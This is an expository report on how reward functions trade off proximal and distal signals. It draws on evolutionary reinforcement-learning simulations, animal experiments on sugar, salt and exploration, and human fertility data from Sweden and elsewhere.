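Bailey (2024), in *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, changed the agents' world during the simulation. The agents, called Ents, eat plants, mate and live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time. The initial reward function gives 0.3 per unit of food eaten, 1 for a birth and 0.3 for picking up a coin, with penalties for injury and early death. It therefore mixes a distal reward with several proximal ones, including the reward for coins, which have no use.

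Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), changes all the weights except the one for pain. It works as follows:

1. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for every kind of reward, and an expectation of how much of that reward an Ent should have collected by each age.
2. The Ent keeps a running total of each reward during its life.
3. When it becomes a mother, it compares each total with the expectation for its age.
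4. If the total is higher, its child inherits a slightly higher weight and a slightly higher expectation. If the total is lower, both go down.

A mother that happens to collect many coins raises her child's reward for coins, whether or not coins are useful. Reproduction corrects this, because Ents that spend their time on coins have fewer children to pass the habit on to. All the Ents share one neural network, which learns from everyone's rewards, so a change in the weights affects behaviour only as it spreads through the population. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

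With a fixed policy, the population always survived at 30 coins per 10 seconds and always died out at 50 or more. In the main experiment, Bailey started at 10 coins and steadily increased the supply to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. The "genes" in the table control traits such as body size and lifespan.

| What could change during the run | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
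| Nothing | Died out | Died out |
| Genes | Died out | Died out |
| Behaviour, through learning | Died out later | Died out later |
| Behaviour and genes | Died out | Died out |
| Behaviour and rewards | Survived | Survived |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | Survived and grew | Died out |

Learning alone prolonged survival by about half but did not prevent collapse. These Ents already had a reward for births and a penalty for early death, so a distal reward was not enough to save them. Four coins gave more reward than a birth, and coins were plentiful. When the rewards could change, the reward's weight on coins fell close to zero. Ents still picked up nearby coins but would not leave food or a mate to get them.

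The bottom row shows that evolving the body as well could help or hurt. When coins increased quickly, harmful genetic variation helped to destroy the population before its rewards had adjusted, and this happened in repeated runs. When coins increased slowly, the Ents evolved to be about half as heavy, with lifespans of 118 seconds instead of 200. The population became very large and collected nearly every coin. The Ents still had the useless reward, but they had evolved bodies that let the population thrive despite it.

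Bailey also made the coins useful or harmful. "Vitamins" increased an Ent's energy and chance of reproducing. The weight for collecting them rose from 0.3 to its maximum of 1, while the weight for ordinary food fell. The weight for "poisons" dropped almost to zero. In a further test, Ents that had never encountered coins or vitamins started with a weight of 0.001 for collecting them. The weight stayed near zero for useless coins but rose to the maximum for vitamins.

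These simulations are good tests of flexibility because the environment changed and the population had to respond, but the flexibility belongs to the lineage rather than the individual. The reward for the unfamiliar vitamins took about 15,000 seconds, or 75 full lifespans, to reach its maximum. The reward function also needed a slot for the new item before the item appeared, and Bailey leaves open how agents could add slots themselves. Bailey argues that a reward only for surviving offspring would be too sparse to learn from, but did not run such a population for comparison.

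### Rewarding agents for the success of their genes

A simulation can skip the evolution of rewards by paying agents for fitness directly. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at each step is the number of agents alive, with each one counted in proportion to the genes it shares with the agent receiving the reward. For agent i, this is

r_i = Σ k(i, j) over all living agents j

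where k is the fraction of genes that i and j have in common. An agent that dies receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on, with later copies discounted.

The agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid, where they gathered food, attacked each other and reproduced. In the main version they reproduced by copying themselves, so k was 1 within a family and 0 between families. Training went through four stages. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then learned to reproduce, which led to a lot of violence within crowded families. Next they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food on to the next generation.

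This last behaviour helped the family, which became smaller when the experimenters blocked attacks between relatives. Before the fourth stage, the same test had made the family larger. A designer probably wouldn't think to reward old agents for letting their relatives eat them, so this example illustrates how a distal reward leaves agents free to find their own means.

However, these four stages were clearest with the paper's more proximal "sugary" reward, which was meant to speed up training and rewarded each agent for the food that it and its relatives collected. With the original reward, the same stages appeared more slowly and with setbacks, because a family that gathers food badly takes a while to starve. Since both rewards led to self-sacrifice, the important feature may have been that they counted relatives, rather than how distal they were.

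The experiment also avoided the main difficulties of distal reward. An animal has to learn from its own few offspring, but here each family shared a policy, and training drew on 400 copies of the world running in parallel. The agents could see how closely related their neighbours were and how large their family was. The simulation counted their genes, which no animal can do with its senses. The paper acknowledges that this reward is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

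Families trained this way drove families from a standard evolutionary algorithm to extinction. This result supports the training method as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the other algorithm also selected for family size or survival. The paper does not test trained agents in a changed world.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, studied the same idea in a much simpler setting. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit b. A selfish player never cooperates. Rosseau and colleagues add the other player's payoff to the agent's reward, multiplied by the fraction h of genes that the two share. Cooperating then changes the agent's reward by

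hb − c

so it pays when c < hb. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives.

In one experiment, 64 agents with six genes each learned a separate response to every opponent. They cooperated with opponents related closely enough for the rule to hold and defected against the rest. For example, if the benefit is twice the cost, the opponent has to share at least four of the six genes. Without the added reward, all the agents defected. In another experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart. They cooperated more when most of their games were with close relatives, as would happen in nature if organisms stayed near their birthplace.

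The learning was easy because the fitness payoff came immediately after each choice, and the agents ignored all later rewards. This reward counts as distal only by assumption. Rosseau and colleagues have proposed rewarding the survival and copying of genes in a richer game world, where an action's effects may come much later and involve other agents. They have not yet run those experiments, and the existing experiments do not change the payoffs or the network after training.

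### An inner loop and an outer loop

An engineer who knows the objective can replace births and deaths with a direct score. The two loops of evolution and learning then work like this:

1. The outer loop proposes a reward function, which a list of numbers φ describes.
2. In the inner loop, an agent learns from that reward until it has a policy θ(φ).
3. The outer loop measures how well the policy achieves the objective, ignoring how much internal reward the agent collected.
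4. The outer loop adjusts φ and starts again.

The third step protects against rewards that distract the agent. In the corridor example, a bonus of 0.3 for entering cell 3 made a planner that looked three steps ahead go back and forth and never eat. The outer loop would score that policy at zero and try other bonuses. From cell 4, eating at once is worth 1, and going back first is worth the bonus plus 0.81. With any bonus below 0.19, the planner therefore eats, and the bonus still guides a planner that looks one step ahead from cell 2. The outer loop can find this range by trial, so the designer doesn't have to calculate it.

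Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, apply this method to a designer's hints. One form of their reward is

r_φ = f + φ₂ × (objective reward) + φ₃ × (hint)

where f is a function that the outer loop also learns. If the hint misleads the agent, the outer loop can set φ₃ to zero. The agent's discount factor γ is adjustable too, and the outer loop looks for the settings that give the highest value of

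J(θ(φ, γ)) − λγ

Here J is the policy's score on the original objective and λ sets the strength of a penalty on γ. An agent with a low γ gives little weight to later rewards, so it can do well only if the reward promptly distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The penalty therefore favours more proximal rewards, while J favours rewards that serve the distal objective.

Gupta and colleagues also explain why potential-based shaping may not be enough. Many modern learners use *policy gradients*, which make an action more likely if the rewards after it are high. Shaping bonuses add up to the same total whichever action the agent takes, so they don't change the average update, and they can make individual updates noisier. A learned reward can change the average update and even compensate for errors in the learning method. Gupta and colleagues report that their method performed well even with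 badly chosen hints, which is robustness to a designer's mistakes rather than to a changed environment.

Early searches of this kind used evolution in the outer loop. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that computed the reward in the Hungry-Thirsty world. The best program that used only hunger and thirst beat the best reward from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, because it was not restricted to their list of values. Giving the programs the agent's position as well helped slightly, and adding irrelevant random numbers barely slowed the search.

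In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to produce rewards, using gradients computed through many agents' lifetimes. The learned rewards encoded when to explore and when to use what the agent already knew. They also remained useful for other kinds of learner and when the environment responded differently to actions. Rewards transfer better than policies in such cases because they specify what to achieve rather than how to act. This is direct evidence that an internal reward can differ from the objective and still keep behaviour flexible.

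In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues used the two loops on a larger scale, with agents that played capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game. The distal objective was to win the match, which gives an agent very little information about any single action. Each agent in the population therefore had its own, more proximal internal rewards for events during play. The inner loop trained the agent on these rewards, and the outer loop adjusted them according to which agents won. The agents reached human-level play, which Rosseau and colleagues list among the successes of training agents against one another.

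### Recent searches for rewards

The outer loop can use judges instead of a formula to compare agents. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) started from written instructions for how an agent should drive in Gran Turismo 7. A language model wrote candidate reward functions, and a model that interprets images judged which of the resulting agents drove better, with additional feedback from people. The best agents were competitive with GT Sophy, an earlier agent that races at champion level. This makes reward search possible when a designer can describe good behaviour but cannot measure it. However, if the judges wrongly favour an agent, the search can keep a reward function that a search scoring the true objective would reject.

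The best reward may also change as an agent learns, as Kanagawa and Doya suspected of their newborns and adults. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two small grid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor adds another door and an object to pick up. The agent always gets the task reward for finishing, plus three small bonuses:

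- agency, for any action that changes the agent's position, direction or what it is carrying
- novelty, for situations it has rarely visited
- reactivity, for being close to the goal

A schedule defined by fifteen numbers sets how the weights of the bonuses rise and fall during training. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best schedule. The table gives the average task reward over ten new training runs with the schedule each algorithm found.

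| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule found by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule found by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Schedule found by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule found by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

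The gains over the task reward are small. The best schedule for DoorKey is ahead by about 1.5 standard errors and the best one for KeyCorridor by about 0.7, so chance could explain both. The failures are much larger. In KeyCorridor, the schedules from DE and L-SHADE scored zero in seven of their ten runs.

The likely cause is that the agency and reactivity bonuses reward the agent at every step until it finishes. At the highest weight the search allowed, one bonus could add 0.03 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, collecting that bonus over many steps gives a return of up to 3, while finishing the task gives at most 1. The outer loop should reject a schedule that makes agents delay finishing, but it tested each schedule on a single training run with one fixed random seed, so a schedule could win partly by luck, as in Metoyer's searches. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba attributes the failures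 to the heavier weights that DE and L-SHADE gave to the bonuses.

The order of agency, novelty and reactivity was meant to imitate human development, from infants who discover that they can cause things to happen to adolescents who are especially sensitive to reward. None of the searches found that order. Every schedule they found began with novelty as the largest bonus, which makes sense for an agent that has not yet found the goal. Each candidate schedule required training an agent from scratch, which took 2 million steps for DoorKey. With 12 candidates in each of 15 generations, a search could use about 360 million steps to find a reward for one small task. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba tested the schedules only on the tasks that had produced them, so the experiment does not show whether they would help in a changed environment.

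Some researchers hope to avoid the outer loop by using rewards that would suit any environment. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews several, including *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. An agent that can move in four directions on an open grid can choose which of four squares to reach, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A reward for empowerment is proximal and needs no outer loop, but an agent can earn it by staying in one small area with many options, whether or not that achieves anything else. Belikov proposes to test whether a limited supply of energy would prevent this behaviour by making it unsustainable.

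## Experiments on what animals find rewarding

Biologists have to infer what an animal finds rewarding from what it will work for, whereas a programmer can read a simulated agent's reward function. The inference is hard because the events that might be rewarding usually happen together. A rat that eats a ripe berry tastes sugar, absorbs glucose and becomes less hungry. To find out which of these is the reward, experimenters supply one without the others.

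In the mid-twentieth century, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed an influential theory of what animals find rewarding. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a lack of food, water or another bodily need creates a drive, and behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely. Anything else that an animal finds rewarding, such as a sweet taste, is a secondary reward. In Hull's theory, the inborn reward for eating is becoming less hungry, which is close to "being well fed" in the earlier table.

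A reward equal to the fall in an animal's need at each moment would be hard to exploit if a rise in need counted as a negative reward of the same size. A rat that starves itself until its need rises from 2 to 5, then eats until it is back at 2, receives −3 and then +3. These cancel, as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping. With discounting, the rat's total is negative because the loss comes first. In contrast, a rat can collect a fixed reward for tasting sugar again and again.

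### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. In *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste*, Sheffield and Roby (1950) gave it to hungry rats. The rats drank it in preference to water and learned to run a maze for it, although it did not reduce their hunger. They did not lose interest in it, and in a later experiment, rats that had saccharin for 165 days in a row showed no decline in their preference for it. If sweetness were only a learned predictor of food, the rats should have lost interest once no food followed.

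This proximal reward can harm the animal. Valenstein reported in 1967 that rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin when well fed, but preferred saccharin, which provides no energy, during 30 days of restricted food. This reversal does not always occur, and it may have depended on the glucose that the rats also drank each day, but it can lead to avoidable starvation.

Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, reached a conclusion closer to Hull's. Sweetness alone produced a preference and increased consumption. But unlike sucrose, saccharin did not make animals respond more over time, and it released much less dopamine in animals that already had experience with it. They suggest that a sweet taste works as a learned signal that needs nutrition to sustain it.

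The experiments used different measures, so their results conflict less than the interpretations do. An animal can keep choosing saccharin over water for months without working harder and harder to get it. The simplest interpretation is that sweetness is a weak inborn reward that becomes strong when calories follow.

### Calories without sweetness

In 1968, Holman tested the opposite case, in which animals receive food without tasting it. According to Sclafani (2016) in *Ingestive Classics*, hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, and Holman then infused liquid food directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour.

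Genetic engineering later let researchers remove the taste itself. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice engineered to lack a protein necessary for tasting sweetness. These mice still developed a strong preference for sucrose solution, and drinking it released dopamine in their ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to tasty food in normal animals. In a control described by Scientific American, the experimenters replaced the sucrose with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Normal mice drank more of it than water, but the engineered mice did not.

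The signal for sugar's nutrient value depends on particular brain cells. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, sweet-blind mice got sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups of control mice later chose the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time. Sweet-blind mice without melanin-concentrating hormone neurons chose it 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

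De Araujo and colleagues concluded that their mice preferred sucrose solely for its calories. But sucrose, unlike sucralose, both provides energy and releases glucose in the gut. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*. They offered mice glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice at first found about equally attractive. Within 48 hours the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle, and so were mice that could not taste sweetness. Tan and colleagues then tested other substances.

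| Substance | Provides energy | Activates the gut's glucose pathway | Creates a learned preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG, a form of glucose that the body cannot use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The preference matches the third column rather than the second. Molecules in the gut wall that transport glucose also detect it, and the vagus nerve carries the signal to the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar, six mice still chose sweet drinks over water but drank as much sweetener as sugar. In another experiment, eight mice had a drug-activated switch in the same kind of neurons, and Tan and colleagues added the drug to whichever of two flavours each mouse liked less. The mice's choice of that flavour rose from 18% to 61%, but it hardly changed in mice without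 the switch.

Mice have at least two rewards for sugar. The taste arrives at once and indicates only that something sweet is in the mouth. The gut signal is more distal because it arrives later, when glucose has reached the place where the body absorbs it. Both contribute to the preference for sugar. Mice without sweet receptors still prefer sugar, but less strongly than normal mice, according to a 2024 review, *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*. Later experiments also found a gut pathway that responds to sugar, fat and amino acids, which is closer to a general reward for being fed.

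The gut signal is still only a proxy for nourishment. MDG triggers it without providing energy, just as saccharin triggers sweet taste, and it does not respond to fructose, which does provide energy. The gut signal is one step closer to fitness than taste is, and it is harder to trigger falsely because few substances in nature resemble glucose without being food. Other signals, which these tests did not isolate, may respond to energy itself. Cheap refined sugar triggers both taste and the gut signal, so having two signals does not protect people from eating too much of it.

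### A hated taste that becomes attractive

Sugar is nearly always useful to a wild animal, but the value of salt depends on how much sodium the animal already has. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats have to learn this. They used a salt solution that normal rats find disgusting, about three times as strong as seawater. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and the solution then flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

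Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of sodium shortage, a state these animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any salt. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The drugs did not increase their interest in the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing. Once the rats had recovered their sodium, the salt lever lost some of its attraction, again without the rats having another taste of the strong solution.

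The simplest kind of value learning, described at the start of this report, cannot produce this result. Such a learner stores a single number for the lever, which would have been strongly negative after 50 bad experiences. The number could rise only after the rat had tasted salt in its new state and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain recalculates a cue's attractiveness at each encounter by combining what the cue predicts with the body's current state. The rats had learned that the lever predicted salt, but they must have been born with the tendency to value salt when short of sodium, because they had no chance to learn it.

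The reward is still proximal, since it is for a salty taste. But it changes as soon as the body's needs do, which makes it much more flexible than a fixed liking for salt. The agents in the Hungry-Thirsty simulations also had rewards that depended on their bodily state, but they had to learn by trial and error what to do in each state, and a rat whose sodium runs out may not have time for that.

Hull would have expected part of this, since salt became rewarding when the body needed it. But the lever became attractive before any salt had reduced the need. Newer theories still connect reward to need, but don't require the need to fall first. Hamidi and Deacon describe a family of these theories that derives reward from set points, the levels around which the body regulates quantities such as temperature and acidity. They add that such quantities have lethal limits, so a need is more like a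 condition the animal must satisfy than an amount it should maximise.

### Crossing an electrified grid

Some rewards do not correspond to any bodily shortage. In the 1920s, psychologists at Columbia University measured the strength of rats' motives by making them cross an electrified grid to reach something. *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) collects the results, including two experiments by Nissen. In the first, 20 well-fed and well-watered males could cross to an unfamiliar box with many alleys, which contained wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat. After each crossing, they had about ten seconds to explore before the experimenter put them back at the start. In the second, mothers crossed to reach their newborn litters. The table compares these rats with others tested on the same apparatus.

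| Rats | What lay beyond the grid | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers, 15 hours after giving birth | Their litter | 22.4 |
| Females at their thirstiest | Water | 19.7 |
| Females at their hungriest | Food | 19.0 |
| Females at their most sexually receptive | A male | 14.1 |
| Males with no known need | A box to explore | 6.0 |
| Males that were not thirsty | Water | 3.7 |
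| Males that were not hungry | Food | 2.7 |

The rats accepted shocks to explore, but far fewer than they accepted for food. Nissen was cautious about the result because individual rats varied so much. By the statistics of the time, there was about a 92% chance that rats that were not thirsty really preferred exploration to water. The exploration box was about six times the size of the usual one, so some of the rats may have wanted room to run. Nissen thought this was unlikely to matter much, since the rats got plenty of exercise in their home cages.

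Later experiments listed by Singh and colleagues supported the conclusion. Hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces before eating, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given food or any other reward, and argued that they must have a drive to manipulate things.

As noted earlier, secondary rewards fade but the appeal of exploring does not. This makes it hard to defend Hull by arguing that exploring became rewarding because it had led these animals to food. Nissen had already considered that explanation in 1930, suggesting that a hungry young animal's restless movements bring it both new sights and food, so that novelty itself becomes attractive. In *Nature of love*, Harlow (1958) extended the argument against Hull to affection for a mother, which persists for life after she has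 stopped providing food. Harlow's best-known experiment tested the same idea with eight newborn monkeys, each with a wire "mother" and a cloth-covered one. Four got their milk from the wire mother, but all eight spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one.

Hull's supporters could also add separate drives for exploring, manipulating and soft contact, but a drive was supposed to come from a measurable bodily need. If psychologists can add a drive for every activity that animals enjoy, the theory no longer predicts which activities they will enjoy. The experiments show that reducing a need cannot be the only inborn reward, though it may still be one.

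### How close rats come to a reward for offspring

Contact with living pups is the reward closest to fitness in these experiments. The mothers crossed more often than rats with any other motive, though their lead over hungry and thirsty rats is small enough to be due to chance. Five other mothers, whose litters lay in an unfamiliar cage, crossed only 11.6 times on average. Nissen suspected that these mothers did not recognise their young in a strange place, but the mothers who crossed more often may also have been crossing partly to get home.

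Mothers tested five to seven days after giving birth, when the pups still depended on their milk, also averaged 11.6 crossings. When Nissen separated another group from pups of that age for about four hours before the test, the average was 5.6. A drive that grows with deprivation, as hunger does, should have made them cross more. Each group had only five mothers, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit a reward for certain sights and smells soon after giving birth better than a reward for offspring that survive.

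### Which causes an animal will consider

A late reward is hard to learn from because so much happens before it arrives. Animals partly avoid this problem because they are born ready to connect some events and not others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling demonstrated this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). Their rats drank sweetened water from a spout that produced a flash and a click at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride, gave others an electric shock, and later tested the taste separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but drank readily when their licks set off the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse.

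All the rats had experienced the same two cues, so a learner that simply associated a bad event with whatever came before it would have avoided both. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, which connected illness with taste and shock with the texture of the floor. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on what adult rats have learned about food and illness.

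This built-in bias lets a rat learn from a much later signal. In another 1966 experiment, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling found that rats would avoid a taste even if the illness began more than an hour afterwards. A rat sees, hears and touches many things in an hour but tastes only a few, so the delay matters much less if it considers only tastes. The rat therefore inherits both the reward and a rule about what could have caused it. The rule can be wrong, as it was when rats made ill by X-rays avoided harmless sweet water.

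*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay on an AI discussion forum, describes what might happen without such restrictions. A camper wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If his brain then weakened everything that had led to the unpleasant sight, he might become less keen on camping, which would be useful, but also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider when he saw one. The essay concludes that much of the brain, including early visual processing, must learn from something other than the main reward.

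### A bird that has to practise

The essay applies the same reasoning to songbirds, many of which learn to sing by practising for weeks. Suppose a bird's reward for singing is the quality of its song, from 0 to 1, and its reward for foraging is 0.5. A beginner with a quality of 0.1 would get more reward from foraging, so it would never practise enough to improve. If worse songs earned more reward, the beginner would practise, but it would learn to sing badly. Rewarding improvement would not help a slow learner either, because it would get almost no reward from each session.

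The essay's solution is to give different parts of the brain different proximal rewards, both of which are needed. The part that controls the voice gets a reward equal to the song's quality, here 0.1, and so learns to sing better. The part that decides how to spend the day gets 1 minus the quality, here 0.9, and so chooses practice over foraging until the quality reaches 0.5.

Experiments support the first half of this arrangement. In 2016 Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while a loudspeaker distorted one syllable of the song on some attempts. The neurons' activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose after an undistorted one. They responded to how well the song had gone, although no food or mate depended on it. The second half, in which a worse song makes practice more attractive, is less certain. The essay says that evolution found this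 solution, but relies on a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg that proposes a hypothesis about how birds learn to sing. Hamidi and Deacon cite more general evidence that brains use several reward signals, including a 2024 finding that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of a situation.

### From what reinforces to what is best

These designs are good at identifying what reinforces behaviour. When two drinks taste equally good but only one activates a pathway from the gut, or when a lever becomes attractive before the rat has tasted salt again, few other explanations remain. The designs cannot show that an animal that found different things rewarding would do worse, because none of the experimenters changed what animals find rewarding and counted their descendants.

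Laboratories already breed mice that cannot taste sweetness, so researchers could in principle release equal numbers of these and normal mice into a large enclosure and see which had more descendants after several generations. The result would depend on which foods grew in the enclosure and whether anything sweet there was poisonous.

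## Human population data and whether evolution chose a good level

An experimenter could change what mice in an enclosure find rewarding and then count their descendants, but nobody can do this with people. Researchers can instead use the records of births, marriages and deaths that churches and governments have kept for centuries. People's diets, work and medicine changed enormously in that time, so the records show how well rewards that evolved under older conditions serve reproduction now. Whether evolution chose a good level between proximal and distal rewards is a vaguer question. To answer it, we have to decide what to compare human rewards with, in which environment, and over how many generations.

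### Instincts and the desire for descendants

Evolution could instead have used more proximal rewards by giving people fixed instincts, which reward a particular response to a particular situation. Samuelson and Swinkels mention moths, which seem to have a built-in taste for flying towards light, presumably because it brings them together with other moths. People have a few such responses, such as freezing when in danger. Instincts need no learning and work the first time, but Rayo and Robson argue that no inherited list of them could cover every circumstance.

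Under the most distal alternative, a person would want only descendants and would treat food, warmth and sex purely as means. That person would have to know which means work. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. At that rate, 36% of people would still have no child after 50 encounters. Each birth also comes about nine months after its cause, so few people would discover the connection between sex and birth by themselves.

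Language makes a desire for descendants more practical for humans than for rats, because people can tell each other what leads to descendants and rarely have to work it out for themselves. This helps only where somebody in the group already knows the relevant fact. Foragers could teach their children where babies come from, but they didn't know about vitamins.

The time span matters because selection acts on differences between people within a population. By this standard, a reward is good if people who have it leave more descendants than people with a different reward would have in the same place. A species can therefore spread across the world with mediocre rewards if no better ones ever arise.

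### Food rewards without famine

Obesity is the usual example of mismatch. A tendency to gain weight easily once helped people store energy for an uncertain future, but it does harm where food never runs out. According to WHO's *Obesity*, the share of adults with a body mass index over 30 rose from 7% to 16% between 1990 and 2022, while obesity among children and adolescents rose from 2% to 8%. More than a billion people now live with obesity, and WHO's *Launch of the Global Call on Obesity* (2026) reports that the numbers are rising in every region and income group. The News International's *More than a billion people worldwide are obese, WHO study finds* reports that obesity is more common than being underweight in most countries.

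The increase took about one generation, which is too short for inherited tastes to have changed much. Most of the cause must therefore lie in the environment, as the idea of mismatch requires.

Obesity shows that rewards for food no longer track health well, but the figures are weaker evidence about fitness. WHO attributes about 5 million deaths in 2019 to a high body mass index, but a death after someone has raised their children reduces their number of descendants little or not at all. The figures therefore don't show how much obesity reduces the number of descendants people have, and a person who wanted only descendants would have a reason to avoid obesity only to the extent that it reduced that number.

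### Fewer children in richer countries

Birth rates are a closer measure of fitness. The average woman had 5.3 children in 1963 and 2.3 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a current figure of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs roughly 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. By 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas were below that level, and they held 68% of the world's population, according to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. Rates remain higher in Africa, but they have fallen there too, from almost 7 children per woman in the 1970s to almost 4, according to Our World in Data.

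World fertility may now be below replacement, according to a 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author named Norrick, described in bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They set replacement at about 2.20 births per woman worldwide, because more children die young in poor countries. The UN's central projection puts the crossing two decades later. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the two researchers warn against treating 2026 as the exact year, because fertility is only a few hundredths of a child below replacement and the error in the statistics may be larger than that.

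Contraception is part of the reason. It keeps the proximal reward of sex but removes the result that made the reward useful, as saccharin does with sweetness. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, gives birth control as a case where welfare and evolutionary success are directly opposed, since it improves people's lives but reduces their offspring.

Even so, a low birth rate is not necessarily a failure by evolution's standard. Parents with fewer children can spend more on each. If the money and education pass down the generations, small families might eventually have more descendants than large ones. Several theoretical models predict this, but testing it requires records that cover great-grandchildren.

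### Four generations in Sweden

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had such records for *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Hospital records and the 1930 census gave their parents' occupations and family sizes. The researchers used national registers to trace nearly all of the cohort and its registered descendants to the end of 2009. By then, all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, and great-grandchildren were being born.

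Goodman and colleagues measured worldly success by school marks, university entrance and family income. They measured reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. They also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness by predicting how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplying that number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the cohort member, and adding up the results. For example, if a woman has two children who are past childbearing and four grandchildren who are each predicted to have one more child, her children add nothing, her grandchildren add 0.25 each, and her estimated fitness is 1.

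The table shows how the cohort members' own childhood circumstances affected them. The numbers are in standard deviations, or an equivalent scale for university entrance, and are adjusted for birth weight, mother's age and similar factors.

| Outcome for the cohort member | Parents had 1–2 children rather than 7 or more | Parents had higher non-manual rather than unskilled manual work |
|---|---|---|
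| School marks | +0.33 | +0.41 |
| Entering university | +0.96 | +1.41 |
| Family income | +0.21 | +0.77 |
| Estimated long-term fitness | −0.12 | +0.10 |

Children from small families did better at school and earned more, especially if their parents were well off. Most of these advantages persisted among their children and grandchildren, but they did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families had slightly higher estimated fitness on average, even counting those who died young, and there were more of them per family.

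The same was true of the families the cohort members had themselves. Their long-term fitness rose linearly with their number of children, up to the largest families. Yet they averaged only 1.7 children, or 2.3 among those who had any. They were at least in their mid-thirties when the contraceptive pill went on sale in Sweden in the 1960s, so the pill cannot explain most of this low fertility.

Small families are unlikely to overtake large ones in number of descendants in later generations. For a couple with two children to catch up with a couple with four over three later generations, their descendants would need to have 26% more children per person in each generation, since 1.26³ is about 2. Goodman and colleagues found no increase at all, and the socioeconomic advantage of small families was fading. Parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort, 1.1%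 among its children and 0.3% among its grandchildren.

People in the study who had many children may have been healthier or fonder of family life, and may have passed that on, so the straight line does not show what one more child would have done for a particular couple. The fitness estimate also assumes that birth and death rates stay at their 2009 levels and are the same for rich and poor descendants. And Sweden's welfare state protects children in large families more than most countries do. But each of these errors would have to be large to cancel out a gain of 26% per generation, and smaller studies in the United States and Germany, which followed only one generation of children, agree with the Swedish result.

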